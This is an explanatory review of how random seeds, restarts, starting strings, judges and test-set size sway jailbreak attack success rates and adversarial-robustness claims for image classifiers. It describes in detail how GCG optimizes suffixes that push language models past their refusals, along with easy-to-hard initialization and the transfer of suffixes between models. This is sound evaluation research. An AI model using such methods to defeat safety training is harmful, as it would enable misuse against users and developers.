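# How much red-teaming results depend on random seeds, starting points and implementation details

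## What an attack success rate measures and where chance enters

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, this often means looking for inputs that make a model behave badly. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for things like malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round those safeguards. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for help with a phishing website may comply if the request is part of a role-play, is encoded, or ends with a string of odd characters.

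One working jailbreak is enough to prove that a model has a vulnerability. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and does not object to it. Problems arise when people want to make comparisons, such as whether a model is safer than last year's or whether a new attack beats an old one. These comparisons need a number, usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack obtained a harmful answer, according to some judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 of them reported ASR.

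Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used test set with its own evaluation code, give a formal version. For one harmful request *y*, which they call a behaviour,

ASR(*y*) = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *x₁* to *x_N* are the attack prompts written for that behaviour, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the answer of the model under attack (the target model), and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The average over all behaviours is the headline figure. If the attack delivers one final prompt per behaviour, *N* is 1 and each behaviour is a plain yes or no.

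In the formula, *x*, *f* and *c* each depend on a series of decisions that the notation doesn't show, and several of those decisions involve chance.

### One request through the pipeline

Someone first has to choose the requests for a test set, such as one for help with a phishing website. Models answer some requests more readily than others, so a different selection gives a different rate, and some selections include requests that are barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues went through 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. With no attack, this set produced "success" rates of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B, two open models from 2023, so an attack's success rate on it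 can include many prompts the model would have answered anyway.

One remedy is to report the rate without an attack next to the rate with one. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons does this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 264 requests, first unaltered and then with attacks applied. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. A reader who saw only the second figure would credit the attacks with more than twice the 7.57 percentage points they added.

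The attack then searches for a prompt that works. Some attacks have a second language model propose rewordings. Best-of-N samples many random variants of the request, and GCG, a 2023 attack, uses the target's gradients to look for a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to append. Searches like these draw random numbers. The seed is the number that fixes those draws, so a new seed gives a new run of the same procedure. A "seed prompt" is a different thing, MLCommons' name for a harmful request in its original form. The initialization is the text from which the search starts. A restart is a fresh run from a new starting point, usually with only the best result kept. The attempt budget is the number of tries, queries or optimization steps the attack may use on each behaviour.

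Attacks can require a lot of computation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, estimate that GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (evaluations of the network) for a single request. PAIR, one of the attacks that use a second language model, needs much less computation but still calls for up to 60 answers each from the target, the attacking model and the judge. This gives research groups a reason to run an attack once, on part of a test set, and publish the result.

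The attack prompt then goes to the target model, which involves choices that look like routine technical details. Software wraps the prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. It may also add a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and may load the model at reduced numerical precision to save memory. The model then writes its answer token by token, and the temperature sets how randomly it picks each one. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant choice in this research but an unrealistic one, since deployed chatbots normally sample.

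Greedy decoding does not remove all chance. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) repeatedly sent the same harmless prompts to two commercial Claude models at temperature zero and did not always get the same text back. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), randomness from graphics processors is usually negligible for models run on a researcher's own machines, and switching to a hosted service changed success rates by one to three percentage points at most.

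Evaluators also have to choose how many tokens the target model may generate. Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

Finally, a judge scores the answer. The judge can be a person, a classifier trained for the job, a general language model with instructions, or a list of refusal phrases, where an answer containing none of them counts as a success. When Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated judges, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A language model judge also has its own temperature, so its verdict on the same answer can change between runs. In an example from Monteuuis and colleagues, seven of ten answers are plainly harmful and three are borderline, and the judge calls a borderline answer harmful half the time. The same attack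 with the same ten answers can then have a success rate anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on the three borderline verdicts.

### One attempt or many

Averaging the verdicts requires a rule for when a request counts as broken. Under single-trial scoring, the attack produces one final prompt, the target model answers it once, and the request counts as broken if the judge flags that answer. Under many-trial scoring, the attack may collect dozens or thousands of answers, and the request counts as broken if the judge flags any of them.

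A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in fifty will nearly always count as a failure under single-trial scoring, and nearly always as a success under many-trial scoring if enough trials are allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because the rate counts goals reached and leaves out how many attacks failed along the way. Both rules are valid, but they suit different purposes. The many-trial figure is better for a developer worried about an attacker who can use a script to keep trying. Single trials, preferably many of them, are better for finding out how dependable a given jailbreak prompt is.

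Many-trial scoring also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favour, as Beyer and colleagues point out. Even a very good judge might wrongly flag one harmless answer in a hundred. Over a hundred attempts on a model that never complies, such a judge would raise at least one false alarm about 63% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors on near-identical answers probably are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of attempts. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking successes by hand, especially for many-trial attacks.

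### Noise and bias

Some of these choices add noise and others add bias, and reducing one does not reduce the other. Noise is scatter around a value. If an attack succeeds on 38% of requests with one seed and 46% with the next, the average over ten seeds will normally be closer to the long-run rate than a single run would be. Bias is a shift in the value itself, so repeating the run does not remove it. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases counts this response as a successful attack every time.

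For judges the arithmetic is simple. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one answer per request, the expected attack success rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example two models are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. That is a gap of fourteen percentage points between two equally safe models, and a larger test set would only make people more confident in it.

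Selection can also turn noise into bias. If a team runs five seeds and reports the best result as the performance of a single run, it biases the reported success rate upward. Reporting the mean of the five runs reduces the noise without adding this bias.

Chance also enters through the target model. Training a language model involves random draws, so the same recipe run twice gives two somewhat different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) attributes 49% of the variation in vulnerability between models to the data recipe, 32% to the seed of the first, general training stage, and 19% to the seed of the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour. The exact split deserves little weight because the estimates are so uncertain (the data recipe's share could be anything from 12% to 70%). But if training seeds account for anything like half the variation,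 a defence tested on one trained model has been tested on a sample of one from the models the same recipe could produce, a limitation researchers seldom mention.

### What the size of the test set does

Even with a perfect judge, a deterministic model and a single agreed attack, the rate would still be uncertain, because the test set is a sample. Its 150 sentences stand in for the harmful requests that users might send, which are what people care about.

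The standard binomial model treats each request as a coin flip with the same unknown chance *p* of success. With *n* requests, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Beyer and colleagues work through the case of 75 successes on 150 requests, an observed rate of 50%. The standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

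Common test sets are of roughly this size. Beyer and colleagues put the typical range at 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only part of a set, with published evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. The same binomial calculation gives these intervals for a rate of about 50%:

| Harmful requests | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | smallest subset cited by Beyer and colleagues | 34% to 66% |
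| 100 | JBB-Behaviors | 40% to 60% |
| 150 | the worked case above | 42% to 58% |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | 44% to 56% |
| 400 | HarmBench, text requests only | 45% to 55% |
| 520 | AdvBench | 46% to 54% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests. Breaking a result down by topic widens the interval quickly, because each topic has only some of the requests. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, has 24 requests for each kind of hazard. If an attack succeeds against a model on 12 of them, the interval runs from 29% to 71%.

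The usual error bar, the rate plus or minus two standard errors, stops working when the attack success rate is near zero, where developers hope it will be. If an attack fails on all 100 requests, this formula gives an error bar of zero width, whereas the exact binomial interval reaches up to 3.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) advises against the formula for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. It also reports that the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, performs poorly on small sets, and it recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones.

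Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the draw of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model repeats its own answers on every run, these scores do not reliably show that the second is better, because chance in which questions are drawn moves such a score by about five questions.

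Which noise matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance across the wider universe of similar ones. Estimates for the wider universe need a wider interval, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while it remains uncertain whether they differ more broadly. Claims about a model's safety are nearly always about the wider universe. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow for them, because it assumes that the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send, and AdvBench is not a random sample of those requests.

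There are two questions to ask about each seed, starting point, setting and judge: how many percentage points it moves the attack success rate, and whether it changes which attack or defence looks better. A large effect on the rate doesn't necessarily change the ranking. A change that raises every attack's rate by twenty points makes comparisons between papers unreliable but can leave the ranking within each paper intact, while a three-point shift in one defence's rate can reverse the order of two defences that were two points apart.

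## Random restarts and failed defences in image classification

Researchers who attack image classifiers faced both questions years before chatbots were common. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Several published defences against adversarial examples looked strong mainly because the attack used to test them stopped too early or started from a single point.

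Papers in this field usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The figure is an upper limit on the network's real robustness, because a better attack might make the network misclassify more pictures.

### How projected gradient descent works

The attacker needs a limit on how much the image may change, most commonly a cap ε on the change to each colour value. With ε = 8/255, a standard choice for small photographs, each value on a scale of 0 to 255 may move up or down by at most 8. The permitted images form a box around the original, with one dimension for every colour value.

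Inside the box, the attacker looks for a picture with a high loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), as described by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each colour value, and move every value a fixed step α that way.
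3. Move any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.

The attack repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. In symbols, each round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

where *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss and Π is the projection. With restarts, a picture counts as broken if any run succeeds, as in many-trial scoring.

PGD uses only the slope at its current position. If the loss surface is smooth, most starting points lead to about the same final loss, so the choice hardly matters. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly. Their defended network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was 93.2% accurate against PGD with 40 steps and one start. With 100 steps and 20 starts, which takes 50 times the computation, accuracy fell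 to 89.3%.

If the loss surface is rugged, PGD gets stuck at a nearby local maximum, so the result depends largely on the starting point. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran 10,000 restarts on individual images and found some where the attack succeeded only from a good starting point. A single run will usually fail on such an image, which is then counted as safe.

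### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-documented case is ALP, a Google Brain defence introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). It builds on adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. ALP also compares the network's logits (its raw scores for each class) on a clean picture and on the altered version, and penalises the network when they differ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

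Their attacks aimed to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, and could change each colour value by up to 16/255 in either direction, in at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Ten such steps cover at most 20/255, but the allowed range is 32/255 wide, so a run that started near one end could not reach the other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that the Google team had released. With the team's own evaluation code, raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 cut accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps with the same perturbation limit of 16/255. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attack's target class 98.6% of the time. Their plots showed that ALP sometimes made the loss surface around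 an image bumpier, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded.

The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% is not quite a like-for-like comparison. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased networks. That dispute doesn't affect the measured effect of going from 20 steps to 100, because Engstrom and colleagues tested both on the same network.

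Mosbach and colleagues separated the effect of longer runs from that of restarts. They also tested two related methods from the same Google paper that need less computation than ALP: clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered pictures, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Google had not released networks for these, so they trained their own. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 pictures per test set. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

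| Test set and defence | Default PGD, one start | Longer run with bigger steps, one start | Same run, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
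| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the default attack used 40 steps of 2.55 (on a scale of 0 to 255), and the strongest used 200 steps of 50 with 10,000 restarts. On the other two test sets, the default used 10 steps of 2, and the strongest used 400 steps of 4 with 100 restarts. Within each test set, the size limit was the same for all attacks.

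For logit squeezing on MNIST, running the attack for longer lowered accuracy under attack by about 32 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. Restarts lowered it by only five or six points for logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 and for the ALP network on Tiny ImageNet, but those attacks used a hundredth as many restarts, so the results don't show that the starting point matters less on photographs. The adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, which would be expected if their loss surfaces were smoother.

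The stronger attack also reversed the ranking of two defences. On Tiny ImageNet, the released ALP network is about six points more accurate than the adversarially trained network under default PGD, but nearly thirteen points less accurate under the strongest attack. The two networks differ in more than the defence, since the ALP network had first been trained on all of ImageNet. When Mosbach and colleagues trained both kinds from scratch, adding ALP to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack only from 16.3% to 16.5%.

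One MNIST network trained with ALP and no other defence did hold up, keeping 88.9% accuracy through all 10,000 restarts, slightly more than adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the network was really robust or had a loss surface that made adversarial examples hard to find, even for their strongest attack. Surviving many restarts therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust, although more restarts can expose a false claim of robustness.

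### Obfuscated gradients and tailored attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had described the general problem a month before the ALP paper, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence has obfuscated gradients if it leaves the attacker without a useful slope to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

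They sorted the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input. Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defence adds randomness. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation, which make the gradient too large or too small to use. Each type has its own remedy. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at every step, so one unlucky draw can't send the search the wrong way.

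Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Another is that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this use in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the five signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might be incomplete.

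By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Two of these defences show different ways chance can affect a test.

The first, *k*-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly. Its inventors had tested it with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. When they ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then averaged the slope of the loss over 20,000 random points around the picture at every step, which smoothed out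 the jumps. This reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0% on a plain network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. Restarts would have shown that something was wrong with the original figures, but averaging the slope gave a much better estimate.

In the second defence, the classifier itself was random, drawing new random numbers each time it scored a picture. A simple attack with random changes and thousands of restarts pushed its MNIST accuracy below 50%. The cause was unstable scores rather than the weakness to noise in the picture that the result seemed to show. The classifier got even unaltered pictures wrong 5% to 10% of the time when asked repeatedly, so an attacker could submit the same picture until it failed. At a 5% error rate, fifty independent submissions would produce at least one mistake 92% of the time. Drawing more random numbers per picture would make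 the classifier more stable but slower.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but nobody has time to attack every defence by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a minimum test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, then halve the step size when progress stalls and continue from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients, so obfuscating the gradients doesn't stop it.

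Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. They tested networks with random components separately. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of the 49. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 networks and thirty points for eight of those. One MNIST network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The median drop was about four points, so most of the published figures were roughly right, though a minority were badly wrong. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a figure that the original team had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

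The ranking of the defences also changed. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest published accuracy, 68.7%. AutoAttack cut this to 36.45%, below the 44.04% for a network from Mądry and colleagues that was two years older.

The separate test of randomised defences illustrates the difference between noise and bias. Croce and Hein classified the same adversarial images five times, and the standard deviation was never above 0.85 points. Yet the defences' accuracy under AutoAttack was between 5.9 and 37.7 points below the published figures. If the original teams had repeated their weak attacks and added error bars, the bars could easily have been narrow even though the reported accuracy was too high.

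AutoAttack can itself overestimate a defence's robustness. It left a *k*-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, but a longer Square Attack with ten restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They fix the size limit for each test set (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, under the rule described above) and run the attack themselves instead of accepting the figures that a defence's inventors submit. If AutoAttack's result looks unreliable, the software flags it and they try further attacks. A separate column gives the network's lowest known accuracy under any attack, so outsiders can correct an entry with a tailored attack.

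The RobustBench leaderboard is reliable partly because it excludes networks that have zero gradients, involve randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each image. It leaves them out because no standard attack works well on all of them. Its rankings therefore provide little evidence about those kinds of defence. RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

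### A better search can replace restarts

Restarts add little on the networks that RobustBench lists. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Yamamura, Sato and colleagues tested 64 of these networks with APGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack. Going from one start to five raised APGD's success rate by less than half a percentage point on all but one network.

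They then changed the search with an attack called ACG, which combines the current slope with the direction of earlier moves to search more widely through the box. A single 100-step run from the centre of the box, with no random numbers, did at least as well as five 100-step APGD runs on about three quarters of the networks. On the network with the largest gap, one ACG run succeeded on 53.4% of pictures in about seven minutes, while five APGD runs succeeded on 49.7% in 22 minutes. ACG changed which wrong class it was moving towards at least once on 42% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 1.4% for APGD, and nearly all its extra successes ended in a different class.

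So a large effect from restarts is partly due to a poor search. But the 64 networks did not include the MNIST logit-pairing and logit-squeezing networks on which Mosbach and colleagues used thousands of starts, so it remains open whether one ACG run would have been enough there.

### Why language models are harder to test

Everyone who attacks a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 searches the same set of permitted changes to each image, and anyone can check a claimed success by measuring the change and looking at the predicted class. The limit is small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so no judge is needed. Real attackers need not respect this convention, but it makes results comparable and in some cases allows proofs. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, worst-case accuracy under permitted attacks is provably at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most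 93.96%.

A jailbreak has no agreed size limit. It can be a short suffix or a long conversation, and two attacks on the same model may search entirely different sets of prompts. The model's answer also has no correct label to check against, so evaluation relies on a judge's opinion about harm. Beyer and colleagues draw a parallel with image classification and expect unreliable evaluation to be a bigger problem for language models, because the tests require more resources and involve more settings, and because safety is subjective.

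In attacks on a deterministic image classifier, the label confirms that every success is real, so the lowest accuracy anyone has found is always the best available estimate of accuracy under attack. Language model answers have no such label, so a higher attack success rate may come from a better search or from a judge that flags harmless answers. Extra restarts create more opportunities for both real successes and false ones.

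## The GCG attack: starting strings and repeated runs

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the closest thing in jailbreaking to PGD. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and papers on new attacks still use it as a baseline in 2026. Both attacks follow gradients, but GCG searches over text, where changes can't be arbitrarily small. PGD usually picks a random starting point and then follows a fixed path, while GCG usually starts from the same string every time and picks its path partly at random. Two GCG runs against the same model can therefore end with quite different suffixes, and one may work while the other fails.

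### How GCG searches

The attacker adds a suffix of fixed length, usually 20 tokens, to a harmful request. Nobody knows in advance what the harmful answer would be, so GCG aims for something simpler, an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way often goes on to comply. The loss measures how improbable the model finds that opening:

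*L*(*s*) = −Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *q*, *s*, *t₁* … *tᵢ₋₁*)

Here *q* is the request, *s* is the suffix, and *t₁*, *t₂* and so on are the tokens of the opening. With the original settings, each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for each of the 20 positions and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token went there.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes a shortlist of 5,120 possible swaps.
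3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on the 512 resulting suffixes, measure the real loss of each, and keep the suffix with the lowest.

Five hundred steps of 512 candidates make up the 256,000 forward passes that Beyer and colleagues counted.

Step 4 is necessary because the estimate in step 1 is rough. A language model represents each token as a vector, and GCG treats the loss as a straight line between the old token's vector and the new one's:

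*L*(*e*_new) ≈ *L*(*e*_old) + ∇*L* · (*e*_new − *e*_old)

This estimate works for tiny changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, while using GCG for a different purpose, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the biggest improvements tended to come from near the top. So the gradient narrows the choice, but it often doesn't distinguish good swaps from mediocre ones.

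The random draw in step 3 therefore matters a lot. Each batch covers about a tenth of the shortlist. Two runs from the same string begin with the same shortlist, but they make the same first swap only if the best candidate in one batch is also the best in the other, which happens about 5% of the time. Once their swaps differ, the runs have different suffixes, gradients and shortlists. GCG carries only one suffix forward, so if a run reaches a point where no single swap helps much, it has no other suffix to continue from.

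How much this affects the attack success rate depends on how the attacker uses GCG. The attacker can run a separate search for each request, so 50 requests take 50 searches, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. The attacker can also use GCG to optimize a universal suffix on many requests at once by minimizing their combined loss. A single search then determines the result for every request, so one unlucky run can bring the whole rate close to zero.

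### Three runs on each model

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, measured how much universal suffixes vary. They ran GCG three times on each of 21 models or groups of models. Each run used 25 AdvBench requests and lasted up to 24 hours, and they kept the lowest-loss suffix from each. Most of their tests covered 13 open models. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one.

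Three of the runs optimized a suffix with GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat together, yet two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from these models on AdvBench. A team that picked one of these runs at random would have had a two-in-three chance of reporting a success rate of 0%. For the 13B model alone, two of the three suffixes also failed on every request. The average success rate was 4%, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests.

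The search getting stuck does not explain all of this variation. Meade and colleagues note that some runs had not converged after 24 hours, and a few of the failures might have succeeded with more time. But most teams have less computing time than that, so they would face at least as much variation.

They also repeated an experiment from the 2023 paper, with its 500 steps and its judge, which looks for refusal phrases:

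| Target and requests | Published in 2023 | Best of three runs | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, requests used in the search | 100.0% | 96.2% | 88.5% ± 13.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, new requests | 98.0% | 93.3% | 75.8% ± 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, requests used in the search | 88.0% | 84.6% | 50.0% ± 30.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, new requests | 84.0% | 59.7% | 38.0% ± 19.8 |

On Llama 2, with the requests used in the search, the best run nearly matched the published 88%, while the other two averaged about 33%. Reporting only the best run would make the replication look successful, while reporting only the mean of all three would make GCG look barely half as effective as published. Meade and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2023 figures to their random choice of 25 requests. Three runs are too few to tell whether the 2023 result was lucky.

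The 2023 paper was best known for its finding that suffixes transfer between models. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and reported that they also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meade and colleagues made new suffixes from the same groups of source models and found some transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but an average gain of zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. The last three had been trained with preference optimization, a kind of safety training in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

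Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the original result. Their suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly to GPT-4. When they followed the 2023 set-up on 388 new requests, they got similar success rates on four open models. The disagreement is mainly about how far the finding generalizes. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer to some models, while Meade and colleagues showed that a fresh run of GCG usually doesn't produce one that transfers widely. They asked researchers to state how many runs lie behind a claimed success rate, which takes little effort compared with doing the runs.

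The amount of variation also depends on the target. The attack succeeded within the first few steps of the search on models trained for safety only by imitating example answers. Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B had lower average attack success rates and much larger differences between runs. Repeated runs are therefore most necessary on models that resist the attack fairly well, but each run also takes longest on those models.

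A judge's mistakes could account for some of the variation in jailbreak experiments, but GCG runs can also end far apart when there is no judge. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 features, most of them hard for it, and scored the results by how strongly the feature responded. They ran three searches from each of two starting prompts per feature. Among runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the best and the worst was 20% of the strongest response found in a large collection of ordinary text. The starting prompt mattered too, with fluent text beating random tokens in 62% of cases. The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, since the features were chosen to be difficult and each step tried only 32 candidates instead of 512.

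### Choosing the starting string

GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks, a choice with no special justification. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, compared it with rows made from each of three other symbols and found that the loss fell at different speeds. They tested only one request, so the differences could easily come from the random batches.

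Their own proposal, "easy-to-hard" initialization, made a bigger difference. The attacker first finds a suffix for an easy request, here one about fraud, and then uses it as the starting string for all the others. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, this change alone raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 68% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64. The 14-point gain in success rate amounts to only seven requests, and its standard error is about ten points if the two rates are treated as independent samples. The eightfold drop in steps is much harder to attribute to chance. Combining this initialization with two other changes produced an attack called I-GCG, which succeeded on all 50 requests.

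In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why a borrowed suffix helps. Complying and refusing correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and they found that attacks on different requests gradually converge on a single direction that suppresses refusal. A suffix that worked on one request therefore starts the next search partway along that direction.

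Easy-to-hard initialization starts every later search from the same suffix, so luck in the first search affects all of them. Fifty searches started this way are not independent samples, and the only way to see how much the first suffix matters is to repeat the whole procedure with a new one.

A good starting string can also hide differences between attacks. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a descendant of GCG that penalizes refusals after the affirmative opening and ranks token swaps differently. With the easy-to-hard start, both I-GCG and TAO-Attack reached 100% on Llama 2 7B Chat. From a fixed plain string, I-GCG reached 68% and TAO-Attack 92%. TAO-Attack did worse from the plain string even with a limit of 1,000 steps per request, compared with 500 from the easy-to-hard start.

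Xu and colleagues then compared three plain starting strings on the same model:

| Row of | I-GCG success rate | I-GCG average steps | TAO-Attack success rate | TAO-Attack average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signs | 65% | 611 | 95% | 201 |
| Hash signs | 60% | 666 | 90% | 326 |
| Exclamation marks | 65% | 582 | 100% | 243 |

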